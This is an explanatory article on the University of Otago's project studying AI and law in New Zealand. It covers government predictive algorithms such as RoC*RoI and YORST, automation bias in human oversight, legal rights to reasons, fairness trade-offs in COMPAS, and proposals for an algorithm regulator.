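# The University of Otago's Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project

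## The project's founding and the government algorithms it examined, 2017–2018

The Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project was a University of Otago study of what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for the country's law and public policy. Lawyers, philosophers and a computer scientist ran it with money from the New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust that supports legal research. They published a report in 2019 on the statistical tools that government agencies use when making decisions about people, and a second in 2021 on work.

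Colin Gavaghan, an associate professor of law, led the project. The University of Otago's founding announcement also listed James Maclaurin, a philosopher of science and ethicist, and Alistair Knott, a computer scientist working on AI. John Zerilli, from the philosophy department, and Joy Liddicoat joined them as co-authors of the first report. The New Zealand Law Foundation, in *Major new study to tackle artificial intelligence law and policy* (2017), put its grant at $400,000 over three years, from a $2 million fund for law and policy on information technology. The figure had risen to $432,217 by May 2019, according to the University of Otago (2019). Lynda Hagen, the foundation's director, called this the "lion's share" of what the fund had distributed, although it was little more than a fifth of the $2 million.

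The researchers began with four headings: responsibility and culpability, transparency and scrutiny, employment displacement, and "machine morality". Gavaghan's early examples included crime-prediction software, AI lawyers and the question of whom a driverless car should protect in a crash. The researchers soon dropped much of this range. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) explained in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* that they had wanted narrower topics on which New Zealand could contribute to an international discussion. They settled on predictive tools in government for the first phase and the effects of AI on employment for the second.

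The team studied government first because a small state can change the practice of its own departments fairly quickly, whereas rules for multinational companies depend on slow international agreements. If anything, the team thought the technology of Google and Facebook needed regulating more urgently. It also expected the lessons from government to carry over to companies, since both build their models with much the same techniques. But it acknowledged that rules for a ministry and rules for a company may look quite different because the two have different social functions. Feasibility also shaped the second phase. New Zealand might not control the technology of foreign companies, but it might control some of the effects on its own workers.

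### Why predictive models and not "AI"

The team defined a predictive model as a tool that guesses an unknown outcome from known inputs, and that its makers have derived from training data, meaning past cases in which they know both the inputs and the outcome. Despite the name, the outcome need not be in the future. The report uses the example of height and weight. If each person in a sample is plotted on a graph by height and weight, linear regression finds the straight line that fits the points with the least error. If that line were weight in kilograms = 0.9 × height in centimetres − 85, the model would guess 68 kilograms for anyone 170 centimetres tall, whether or not the sample contained such a person. Many government tools guess a yes-or-no outcome, and the usual method for that is logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability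 between 0 and 1.

The team chose not to frame its study around "AI" because a regulator needs to know what falls within its remit, and the team found no definition of AI precise enough for that purpose. The AI Forum, a New Zealand industry body, had defined AI as "advanced digital technologies" that do what would require intelligence in a human. Gavaghan and colleagues asked how advanced a technology must be to qualify. Most people could not explain how a pocket calculator or a self-opening door works, yet most would consider both too simple to count as AI, seemingly because they are familiar.

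"Predictive model" is a more clearly defined term, and it also covers old tools. Insurers were estimating life expectancy from mortality tables in the eighteenth century, and the team considered even such a table a simple form of machine learning because it applies a pattern from known cases to new ones. A neural network, which learns by adjusting the weights on links between many small processing units, does the same in a far more complex way. The team therefore held that old and new tools raise the same questions about how accurate the model is, whether its users keep thinking for themselves, whether the people affected can get an explanation, and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

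This seems to identify the right questions but understate how hard they are to answer. An official can read the weights in a small regression model, but nobody can follow how a deep neural network gets from its inputs to its output, as Gavaghan and colleagues conceded. An agency that uses one needs another tool to produce explanations. The difference mattered less in New Zealand in 2018 than it might have elsewhere, because the best-known government tools were regressions and checklists.

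The definition also excludes some tools with serious consequences. New Zealand's Clinical Prioritisation Access Criteria, for example, rank patients for elective surgery by clinical factors. The team excluded such ranking systems because they make no predictions that can be checked against events and typically need no training. The team accepted that this distinction may matter little to the people affected, and argued that some rules should depend on the harm a tool can do, regardless of how it works.

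### The stocktake of October 2018

When the project began, nobody outside government had a clear picture of which algorithms agencies were using. In May 2018, officials proposed a review to ministers in data.govt.nz's *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018) to make that use more transparent and accountable. The review resulted in the *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), which Stats NZ, the statistics agency, produced with the Department of Internal Affairs. The report covers 32 algorithms in 14 agencies. It focuses on "operational" algorithms, which make or materially inform decisions with a significant impact on individuals or groups. It includes tools for policy research and simple automated "business rules", such as a payroll calculation, only as illustrations.

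Stats NZ concluded that all the algorithms belonged to policies that "deliver clear public benefit" and that humans still made almost all significant decisions. But the evidence for this came from the agencies, which had filled in a standard questionnaire about themselves in June and July.

Otago's researchers called the stocktake an excellent initiative the day after its publication. In the University of Otago's statement (2018), Maclaurin added that a list is very different from an audit. The stocktake contained almost nothing on how accurate the algorithms were or what kinds of error they made, so readers could not tell whether errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others, which is a large part of fairness here. Maclaurin also objected to the language of costs and benefits. A tool that leaves the average person better off can still leave a few unusual people much worse off, which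 a favourable total will not show.

The stocktake had recommended that government consider a centre of excellence to advise agencies. Knott wanted such a centre to evaluate each system as well, by answering four questions:

- How accurate are the system's decisions?
- Is there any evidence of bias in relation to particular social groups?
- Can it give explanations of its decisions?
- If staff use it to inform their own decisions, have they had training in its use?

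The agencies' answers in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Assessment* (2018) support Maclaurin's view. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state's accident insurer, described a tool that estimates how long an injured person will need weekly payments. As evidence of benefit, it reported that since the tool was introduced, client satisfaction had risen from 68 to 78 per cent and the time to set up payments had fallen from eleven days to seven. Neither figure shows whether the estimates were correct. The Department of Corrections gave no accuracy figure for its reoffending score and saw "no current perceived need" for independent expertise, though ACC wanted outside scrutiny.

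The stocktake's list was incomplete. Corrections told the reviewers that it had one operational algorithm, but Gavaghan and colleagues pointed to another tool in the corrections system, the Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale, which estimates the probability of sexual reoffending from electronic records. In a February 2019 law journal article, *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues pointed out that the stocktake barely referred to law and that none of its recommendations would create or strengthen a legal right. They were also wary of the stocktake's reliance on human oversight, for reasons that became a main theme of the 2019 report.

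### RoC*RoI: the risk of going back to prison

RoC*RoI stands for "risk of reconviction × risk of re-imprisonment". Government psychologists developed it in the mid-1990s with statisticians at the University of Canterbury, and Corrections calculates a score for every offender it manages. The score is the probability that the person will be convicted and imprisoned for new offending within five years. It is the product of the two risks, so someone with a 0.8 chance of reconviction and a 0.5 chance of prison if convicted scores 0.4.

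The tool uses logistic regression on about 30 variables, nearly all from the criminal record. They include age at first offence, the number and frequency of convictions, time spent in prison, the length of the latest period at liberty, and the seriousness of past crimes, measured by the average sentence for each type of offence. The variables include sex but not ethnicity. Most are "static", meaning the offender can do little or nothing to change them.

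A score below 0.3 counts as low risk and a score of 0.7 or more as high. The category influences a prisoner's security classification, access to rehabilitation programmes and suitability for parole, as well as how closely staff supervise a community sentence. Judges have also seen the scores in pre-sentence reports. Staff can override a score if they know something that isn't in the record. Corrections defended the tool on the grounds that clinical assessments had previously been done by hand, which took so long that many offenders never had one. That is a fair argument for using some consistent method, but it doesn't show whether this one is accurate enough for parole decisions.

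Tom Hemopo, of the Māori iwi (tribe) Ngāti Kahungunu, brought the main challenge in a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown. According to the Department of Corrections' *Post-sentencing processes*, the claim was made in 2002 and its central allegation was that RoC*RoI and a second assessment tool disadvantaged Māori in the type and length of their sentences. The NZ Herald reported that Hemopo also objected to how the department had consulted Māori and how it had designed and used the tools. The Tribunal heard the case in December 2004.

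The Waitangi Tribunal largely found in favour of Corrections, though it faulted the department for failing to consult Māori while developing RoC*RoI. In a press release, *Corrections welcomes Waitangi Tribunal decision*, the department's chief executive was pleased that the Tribunal had found "no prejudice" in the tool's use. According to the same release, however, the Tribunal concluded only that there was insufficient evidence to establish prejudice. How reassuring that is depends on how much evidence had been gathered, and thirteen years later Maclaurin was still asking for error rates by group.

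### The YORST and the boot camps

The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool (YORST) is a paper-style checklist that the New Zealand Police introduced in 2007. An officer ticks boxes about a young person's circumstances, including their peer group, violence in the family and where they live, and adds up the answers to get a risk score. People chose the questions by hand and, as far as the team knew, no one trained the scoring on data, so the YORST is not a predictive model by the project's definition. Gavaghan and colleagues included it because it caused the same kind of problems as predictive models.

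The project's researchers thought the YORST was well designed for its original purpose, managing the cases of young people at risk. An external review in 2010 had found its factors to be reliable indicators of reoffending. Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using it to help select young people for "boot camps". The camps were for "Young Serious Offenders", a new category of people who had committed a serious offence, had a high YORST score and had offended again after time in custody.

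Critics objected that the camps would probably have held a disproportionate number of Māori, because many of the checklist's items are more common among Māori youth, who are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods and to come from families reported to the child protection service. They also objected that the score counts the conduct of friends and relatives, so it would have helped to punish teenagers for what other people did. This second objection depends on how the score is used, since violence at home is a good reason to offer a young person help but a very poor reason to lock them up, even if it predicts reoffending equally well in both cases. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "normative disconnection" for cases like this, in which a new use of an unchanged technology brings risks that the original rules were not written to address. The team concluded from this case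 that a new use of an old tool needs as much scrutiny as a new tool.

### ACC's claims system

ACC covers injuries regardless of fault and handles around two million claims a year. In July 2018 it announced a system to approve straightforward claims automatically, which it estimated were about 90 per cent of the total. ACC built the system using data from 12 million claims from 2010 to 2016. One logistic regression model predicts the likelihood that ACC would approve a claim, and another predicts how complex the case will be. The inputs include the diagnosis, the claimant's age and whether they are an earner, but not ethnicity or gender. ACC said it chose logistic regression because it is transparent and easy to adjust when policy changes.

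ACC's system can accept a claim or refer it to a member of staff, but it cannot decline one. The stocktake came close to treating this as a complete answer to worries about automation, as many people would. Gavaghan and colleagues disagreed with the general assumption behind it, that tools which only hand out benefits can meet a lower standard. If such a tool is inaccurate enough, many people who need the benefit will not get it. The argument is sound, but it has less force against ACC's design than against most, because a claim that the model fails to accept still goes to a member of staff, so the likely harm to the claimant is delay.

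ACC reported the new system to the stocktake under "business rules", the category for simple automated procedures, of which the reviewers wanted only a few examples. But the system uses two trained statistical models and approves claims with no human involved, which makes it a predictive model on any reasonable reading. Under official principles published the same year, analytical tools should "never entirely replace human oversight".

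### Immigration New Zealand

The 2019 report has about ten pages on criminal justice in its chapter on current uses but mentions immigration only in passing. Most of those pages cover American and British systems that New Zealand did not use, such as the COMPAS reoffending score. The team explained that decisions which can deprive people of their liberty are among the most significant a state makes, although they granted that immigration decisions are also highly important. The choice is hard to defend on the project's own terms. Immigration New Zealand was running a large profiling system, and the team knew it was controversial, since Liddicoat and colleagues cited an April 2018 press report in which critics called the agency's data profiling illegal.

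Immigration New Zealand's submission on data.govt.nz includes much of the detail missing from the report. The agency made 800,000 decisions in 2016/17. Its visa triage system gives each applicant a risk level, which determines how much checking an officer does before deciding. Staff experts write some of the system's rules. Others come from statistical modelling of past decisions, and most of those identify low-risk applicants. In 2018, officers still made every final decision, but the agency was looking into automatic approval for low-risk applicants.

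A model trained on past decisions learns the habits of past officers, good and bad. Applicants who are checked more are also more likely to have a problem found, which then seems to confirm the rule. The legal position is unusual because the Immigration Act 2009 accepts that immigration officials will treat people differently according to their personal characteristics. The agency noted that the Human Rights Act therefore has only limited reach. To a considerable extent, the state may use a person's origins openly instead of relying on proxies for them.

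### How a model can use ethnicity without being told it

Corrections and ACC both pointed out that their models exclude ethnicity. The team replied, in both the report and the journal article, that exclusion guarantees very little, because other inputs that correlate closely with ethnicity can act as proxies for it. The standard example is a postcode, which gives a model some information about ethnicity where different ethnic groups tend to live in different places.

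This can happen in two ways. In the YORST's case, the proxy may predict reoffending well. Poverty and family trouble are associated with reoffending and also fall more heavily on Māori, so an accurate score will still sort young people partly along ethnic lines. In other cases, the data reflect unequal treatment. If 200 people commit an offence in each of two groups of 1,000, and police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, the records will show 100 convictions against 50. A model trained on those records will learn that whatever distinguishes the first group, such as its postcodes, doubles the risk. Testing the model against later convictions will not expose the mistake if the policing has not changed.

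RoC*RoI could have the second problem, since both its inputs and the outcome it predicts are decisions by police and courts. The Tribunal did not have the evidence to determine whether it does in practice. Māori made up half of New Zealand's prisoners and 15 per cent of its population when the Waitangi Tribunal (2017) ruled on another claim by Hemopo. It found that the Crown had breached its treaty obligations by not giving priority to reducing the high rate of Māori reoffending. A score that draws on past convictions and sentences will carry some of the disparity in imprisonment into decisions about security classification and parole.

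Leaving ethnicity out does not protect an agency in law either. The Human Rights Act 1993 covers indirect discrimination, so a practice can be unlawful because of its effect even if nobody intended it. Liddicoat and colleagues raised the possibility of deliberately including protected characteristics instead and then examining the results for each group, but they did not claim to know which approach was better. Examining the results requires reliable records of who is Māori, and those were still in doubt in December 2025. That month, RNZ's *Kaupapa Māori study exposes gaps in prison data and support for Māori* reported researchers' findings that prison data undercounted Māori and that Corrections did not record ethnicity to the national statistical standard.

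## The 2019 report on human control, explanations and fairness

New Zealand agencies usually responded to concerns about error and bias by pointing out that a person made the final decision. Gavaghan and colleagues doubted that this alone protects anyone. In the University of Otago's announcement of the report, Gavaghan warned that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or signs off an automated system's recommendations, could "just offer false reassurance". The team called such a safeguard a "regulatory placebo" because it makes people feel protected without making them safer.

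### The control problem

When an automated system takes over a task, the person who used to do it usually becomes a monitor. A pilot flying on autopilot mostly watches instruments, and a financial trader sets strategies that software carries out. The team drew on human factors research, the branch of industrial psychology that studies people working with machines, to explain why people monitor poorly. If a system is nearly always right, people come to assume that it cannot fail and stop checking it, a problem called automation complacency. They may also trust it over other evidence, including their own senses, which is called automation bias. People are also slow to react when something goes wrong. Drivers in autopilot mode respond much more slowly to a request to take over than they do to events while driving.

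Complacency and bias seem to affect experts as much as novices, and training does little to remove them. This casts some doubt on the value of asking whether staff have been trained to use a government system, one of the four questions Knott had wanted a centre of excellence to ask about each system.

A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if officials check it less carefully. Suppose a tool makes ten errors in 100 cases and a wary official catches eight, leaving two. The agency then buys a tool that makes only four errors in 100 cases, but the official has relaxed and catches just one, leaving three. This invented example shows why the team thought the danger came from generally dependable tools, since users stay alert when a tool is plainly poor.

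Most of the team's evidence came from vehicles and industrial systems, with much less on officials. Its closest example was from the writer Virginia Eubanks, who described child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, being tempted to change their own estimates of risk to match the software's. Researchers at Auckland University of Technology had developed that tool for New Zealand, where the minister Anne Tolley refused to allow a trial, saying that children were not "lab rats". Eubanks's account shows that the software influenced the workers, but not that it made their decisions worse, since a caseworker may be right to defer to a tool that draws on more records. A proper test would give officials some scores known to be wrong and count how many they catch. The team's general claim about monitoring is well supported, but its report left open how large the effect is in a government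 office.

The team also did not want to remove people from every decision. A person can notice facts that a model cannot record. In *Belcher*, a case about supervising an offender after release, New Zealand's Court of Appeal gave the example of someone who becomes tetraplegic in an accident, which would make a risk score based on past offending almost meaningless. In *R v Peta*, however, someone had miscalculated a risk score by hand, and the same court directed that judges should in future receive only electronically scored results of that test.

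So rules about human involvement must require more than somebody's presence. Gavaghan and colleagues thought that a rule officials could satisfy by rubber-stamping might be worse than no rule. They suggested that officials could form their own view before looking at the score, then use the score as a check, but acknowledged that whether this works needs more research.

### Separate roles for people and tools

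The team's main remedy was to stop asking people to watch over reliable machines. Under "dynamic/complementary allocation of function", a tool handles the parts of a task it does almost perfectly, and a person handles the rest. The person cannot interfere with the tool's outputs and often does not see them. Where either can do a task, control can pass between them, as when a driver switches off cruise control. The team thought that ACC's claims system had many of these virtues because it approves straightforward claims by itself and leaves the others to staff.

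For high-stakes decisions, the team generally wanted agencies to use a tool only if it was significantly "better than human". Its examples in 2019 included software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for a group of 83 legal experts. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported much wider gaps from a study in the journal *Science*, which compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

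Gavaghan and colleagues held that the danger from complacency disappears once a tool beats people by a large enough margin, but this doesn't quite follow. A system that is right in 83 cases out of 100 is wrong in 17, and some of those may be among the 36 that a physician would have got right. Microsoft compared the system with physicians, not with physicians supervising it, so its accuracy figures don't show whether a supervising physician would catch those errors or would instead overrule the system when it was right.

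The report treats "better than human" and "near-perfect" as almost the same standard, but they justify different things. If a tool is better than a person, an agency choosing between them has a reason to prefer the tool's decisions. Leaving the tool unsupervised also requires that a supervisor would add little. An automatic gearbox meets both standards, but tools that predict reoffending are much further from perfect. The team noted that people in many fields accept an "AUC" of 0.7, which means that the tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender seven times out of ten.

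The team made an exception for imperfect tools that can do something people cannot, such as finding patterns in very large databases. But it urged great caution, because users will start to relax as these tools improve.

### When rubber-stamping breaks the law

Complacency can also make a decision unlawful. When Parliament gives a power to a particular minister or official, that person must exercise it themselves unless legislation expressly or implicitly allows them to delegate it. They also may not "fetter" their discretion by blindly following a policy. An official who appears to consider a case but just signs off someone else's advice has improperly delegated the decision.

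Gavaghan and colleagues argued that the same rules apply if the advice comes from a predictive model. Officials have always been free to take advice, so they can use a model if they treat its output as advice. But if complacency is as common as the research suggests, some will eventually stop treating it as advice, and people could then challenge their decisions even though the agency's written procedures had not changed.

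The argument seems right in principle, though it would be hard to use in court. An official who agrees with a tool in 98 cases out of 100 may have stopped using their own judgment, or may have checked every case and found the tool right in 98. A challenger would need evidence of how the official worked, such as how long they spent on the file.

To prevent such challenges, the team suggested that agencies could ask Parliament for express authority to delegate decisions to a tool, but only where the tool performed better than a human. It doubted that tools would reach this level in work that calls for real discretion, where nobody can anticipate every case. Some New Zealand statutes already give general powers to delegate, but the delegation must be in writing, and an official who gradually becomes complacent about a tool is unlikely to have put one in writing.

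The European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. New Zealand had no direct equivalent in 2019, though a bill on the courts would allow automated decisions about paying fines in instalments and let people ask for a human review. The team pointed out that a right like this is of little use to people who don't know that a machine made the decision, so it thought any general right to human involvement should come with a right to know about automation.

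### The right to reasons

Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 gives New Zealanders a right to reasons for government decisions that affect them. They can request a written statement that includes the findings on important facts and, with a few exceptions, refers to the information behind those findings. The United Kingdom and Australia do not recognise a general duty for officials to give reasons.

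The courts have also required reasons to be understandable. In *Re Vixen Digital Limited* (2003), the High Court held that reasons required by statute must let a reviewing body follow the thinking behind the decision and let people with an interest in it understand its basis. In *Naidu* (2018), a case under the Privacy Act, a doctor who had applied for specialist training received a sheet of coded scores. A tribunal ordered the college that ran the training to supply the key.

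After these decisions, an agency could hardly answer a request by sending someone a bare risk score or the thousands of weights in a neural network. For any model too complex to read, Gavaghan and colleagues wanted agencies to add an "explanation system", a second tool that estimates, for example, which inputs mattered most in a particular case. They also wanted the models to be open to public inspection, and advised agencies to build them in-house or buy them on terms that allow inspection. Section 23 does not apply to private companies, so a person refused a loan has no comparable right.

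However, an explanation system can explain only the score. If an official made the decision, the person affected also needs to know why the official accepted the score, and an official who has stopped checking the scores may have no real reason to give.

### Should machines explain themselves better than people do?

Four of the report's five authors had already argued that people were asking too much of algorithmic explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) objected to proposals that would require access to a system's inner workings. One came from a House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in some fields even if it was less accurate.

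The report's discussion of explanations begins with how people explain themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the "intentional stance". For ordinary purposes, it is a full explanation to say that Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Officials and judges explain their decisions in the same way, by naming a few factors and saying how they weighed them.

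Yet these reasons may not be what caused the decision, because people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues cited a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and they noted that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They argued that if society accepts such reasons from people, it should accept comparable ones from machines. For instance, a car insurer's system could tell a driver that less driving at night would have put them in the cheapest tier. They considered it a double standard to demand more from machines, and warned that doing so could keep useful tools out of the fields that would benefit most.

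One objection is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues replied that a supreme court's rulings do too, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, regardless of who or what decides. But they conceded that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulation should then bring out the best that AI can do. The Microsoft result suggests that AI may now meet the accuracy condition for some kinds of diagnosis, although it does not address discrimination.

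Some psychologists have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from greater accuracy. They argue that people only imagine they understand human decisions, so holding more accurate algorithms to a higher standard could harm society, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. The magazine added that clear evidence of greater accuracy was essential.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defended the double standard with the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the plane's stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. In terms of the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply. That description is true but leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh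 added that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's, and so have more responsibility for it.

They also doubted that decisions can always be explained in terms of reasons. An image classifier may rely on a mathematical combination of pixel values that doesn't match any human concept. A second model can produce a readable approximation, but nobody can verify that it matches what the classifier computed. This is a serious problem for the report's explanation systems, since section 23 requires the reasons for a decision, not just a plausible account of it.

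Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepted that people are just as opaque as machines but denied that their opacity is equally safe. Human thinking is hidden but fairly uniform, and people have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems differ greatly from one another and change quickly, so they could discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. This argument is persuasive for complex new systems but much less so for a regression that an agency has used unchanged for twenty years. Even for new systems, it may support testing what they do more than explaining how they work.

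The critics are more convincing about accidents and audits, but Zerilli and colleagues are more convincing about what to tell the person affected. Someone refused a benefit needs to know which facts counted against them, while an investigator needs to know how the system was designed. The 2019 report in effect meets both needs by recommending public inspection and explanations for lay people.

### COMPAS and the conflict between kinds of fairness

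Inspecting a tool does not settle whether it is fair, because people mean different things by fairness. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American criminal justice agencies use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over two years, and concluded that the tool's errors disadvantaged black defendants more. Northpointe, the tool's developer, denied any racial bias.

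Each side had a reasonable point. Among defendants who scored seven, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended, so the score meant much the same for both groups, a property known as calibration. But among those who did not reoffend, 42 per cent of black defendants had been rated medium or high risk, compared with 22 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica thought a fair tool would make this mistake equally often with both groups.

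No imperfect tool can achieve both kinds of equality if the groups reoffend at different rates. The invented example below shows why. In each group, the tool identifies 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of those it rates high risk do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| People who reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
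| Rated high risk and reoffend | 60 | 24 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40 of 100 (40%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |

A high rating means the same in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one. The general relationship is:

false-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool identifies. If v and c are the same for both groups but p is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm.

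Suppose the designers require a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent in group A as well, which allows only 10 false alarms. If the tool still identifies 60 reoffenders, 60 of the 70 people it rates high risk will reoffend. That is 86 per cent, against 60 per cent in group B, so a high-risk rating no longer means the same thing in both groups. If the designers instead keep the figure at 60 per cent in group A, the tool can identify only 15 of that group's 100 reoffenders.

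Removing ethnicity from the inputs does not avoid the conflict. Corrections removed it from RoC*RoI after a review in 2003, and the tool remained as accurate because other variables were so closely correlated with ethnicity. A calibrated tool can also be unfair. If a bank scored loan applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignored their individual incomes, its scores might be perfectly calibrated and still exclude creditworthy people from minorities who live in poorer areas.

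Zerilli and colleagues pointed out that the same mathematical limit applies to human decision-makers, so it is no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. That is correct, but the trade-off is much easier to measure in a tool because a tool applies one rule to everyone. Gavaghan and colleagues recommended that agencies consider which kind of fairness suits each use. The advice is sensible, but it leaves a political choice to the agency that runs the tool. Outsiders cannot judge that choice without error rates for each group, which the 2018 stocktake did not provide.

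### What the court allowed in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing in Wisconsin. He argued that the company's secrecy prevented him from checking the score, that the court had sentenced him on group data instead of as an individual, and that the tool unlawfully used his sex as a factor. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could still dispute the score itself, that judges would use their discretion because the score was only one factor, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women.

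New Zealand law might lead to a different result. Under the Bill of Rights Act, the state would have to show that using a protected characteristic served an important enough purpose and limited the right to freedom from discrimination no more than was reasonably necessary. The team thought the characteristic's effect on accuracy would probably be central, and that an agency could not justify including it if the tool worked just as well without it.

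The Wisconsin court did set limits. It called COMPAS a "poor fit" for deciding the length or severity of a sentence, and it required that sentencing judges who use the tool receive four warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
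- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings are accurate but give a judge little to act on. A judge who learns that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders doesn't know whether it has done so for the defendant in court, or by how much, and the secrecy described in the first warning makes it hard to find out. The court was relying on judges' discretion to correct the tool's mistakes, but complacency and automation bias would weaken that discretion.

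## The proposed regulator and the Algorithm Charter, 2019–2026

Gavaghan and colleagues proposed an independent regulator for the predictive algorithms that New Zealand's government uses, because nobody can tell from a single risk score whether a tool treats one group worse than another. That requires comparing the tool's results across thousands of people. Ministers instead launched the Algorithm Charter, which is voluntary.

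### Why rights and self-assessment were not enough

The team valued the existing rights to reasons, privacy and freedom from discrimination, but did not expect the people affected by government algorithms to police their use. Many don't know that an algorithm played a part in their case, and few have the time, money or expertise to challenge it. Those who do complain naturally think of themselves and their families, not of how the tool treats everyone else. Gavaghan added in Scoop's *Regulator needed to avoid risks in government AI use* that people "on the sharp end" often have little economic or political power.

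A 2010 privacy complaint shows that a right may achieve little even when the complainant is correct. A debt collector passed information to a credit reporter through a fully automated process. The Privacy Commissioner decided that this breached the duty to keep personal information accurate, and that someone had to add a note to the record by hand. But the complainant could not show any harm, which the Privacy Act usually requires as well as a breach.

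Agencies could also check themselves. The team found a good local example in the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework (PHRaE), which the Ministry of Social Development had developed with Tim Dare, a professor at the University of Auckland. It is an interactive questionnaire for staff designing services that use personal information. They must say who would benefit and who might suffer, whether the project needs the information, whether the ministry collected it for that purpose, and whether the project would discriminate against anyone.

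The team recommended frameworks of this kind because staff can remove some problems while a tool is still being designed. But designers may only suspect that a tool will worsen an existing inequality, and someone has to study the tool in use to find out whether it does and by how much. An internal questionnaire also gives little help to someone who wants to appeal, because the public cannot see it. Nobody outside the ministry had yet reviewed the PHRaE's results.

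### The eight steps

The team's answer was to keep self-assessment and put a regulator behind it. It offered this procedure as one possibility:

1. An agency that wants a new tool, or a new use for an old one, puts the proposal through a framework like the PHRaE.
2. The agency writes a report on the proposal's accuracy, privacy, transparency and compliance with human rights.
3. If the agency's internal reviewers have doubts, it revises the proposal and tries again.
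4. Once they approve, the agency sends a report to the regulator, with an accuracy rating.
5. If the regulator sees no new risks, or thinks the agency is managing them adequately, the agency can go ahead.
6. Otherwise the regulator can demand more information, impose conditions or, in what the team presumed would be rare cases, refuse permission.
7. The regulator keeps a register of the algorithms in use. Agencies go on assessing theirs and report back every year or every three years.
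8. The regulator publishes an annual report that gives each algorithm's inputs and outputs, unless this would help people to game it.

The YORST, the police checklist for young people at risk, already existed, but using it to select teenagers for boot camps was a new purpose, which would have been enough to start this process. At the first step, before using it this way, officers would have had to say whether they had collected the information for this purpose and whether the plan would discriminate against Māori. For the accuracy rating, they could have cited the favourable review of 2010.

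The regulator could hardly have let the proposal through at step five, because a mistaken high score could now help to put a teenager in a camp. At step six, it could have asked what share of young people with high scores never reoffended, and whether that share was larger among Māori. It could have refused the proposal or made the police drop the questions about friends and relatives. If it had approved the proposal, the register would have listed the boot camps as a use of the checklist, and the police would have had to report on the results.

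The team designed the register for predictive algorithms, so it would not cover the YORST, which is not one by the team's own definition. A remit based on harm would cover the checklist but would be much vaguer.

Politics might have been a bigger obstacle, because the camps were an election promise. The team was unsure whether a rule requiring a fresh assessment for every new use was politically viable. If Parliament had written the YORST score into law, even a strong regulator could not have overruled it.

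### How strong a regulator?

The team preferred a "hard-edged" agency that could demand answers and refuse permission, but thought even one limited to guidance would be useful. It did not specify the agency's form in detail. An existing body could take on the work, as Netsafe, an online safety organisation, had done for complaints about harmful digital communications.

New Zealand already had two systems of prior approval that could serve as models. Medicines need consent before anyone can sell them, and manufacturers must report serious side effects afterwards. Hazardous substances need approval only if they exceed a minimum level of danger. The hazardous substances rule seems the better fit, because a regulator that had to approve every automated calculation would have little time for a tool like RoC*RoI.

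Some people thought it was too early for a regulator. The legal scholar Chris Reed argued that a regulator needs principles based on the risks of AI, which nobody can write until those risks are at least partly known. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that this might be true of AI in general, but that the main risks of predictive algorithms in government were already familiar. The reply is convincing for long-established tools such as RoC*RoI.

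A harder objection was that New Zealand already had a Privacy Commissioner, a Human Rights Commission and Stats NZ. In Britain, a House of Lords committee had concluded that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. The Otago team's own principles also favoured avoiding overlapping regimes. But the team pointed out that relying on existing regulators would require an agency to consult several bodies about one algorithm, that the extra work could overburden those bodies, and that none clearly had the expertise to test a model for accuracy or bias. These are good reasons to put one body in charge but weaker reasons to create a new one, because an existing office with more money could hire the same experts, and the team accepted this option.

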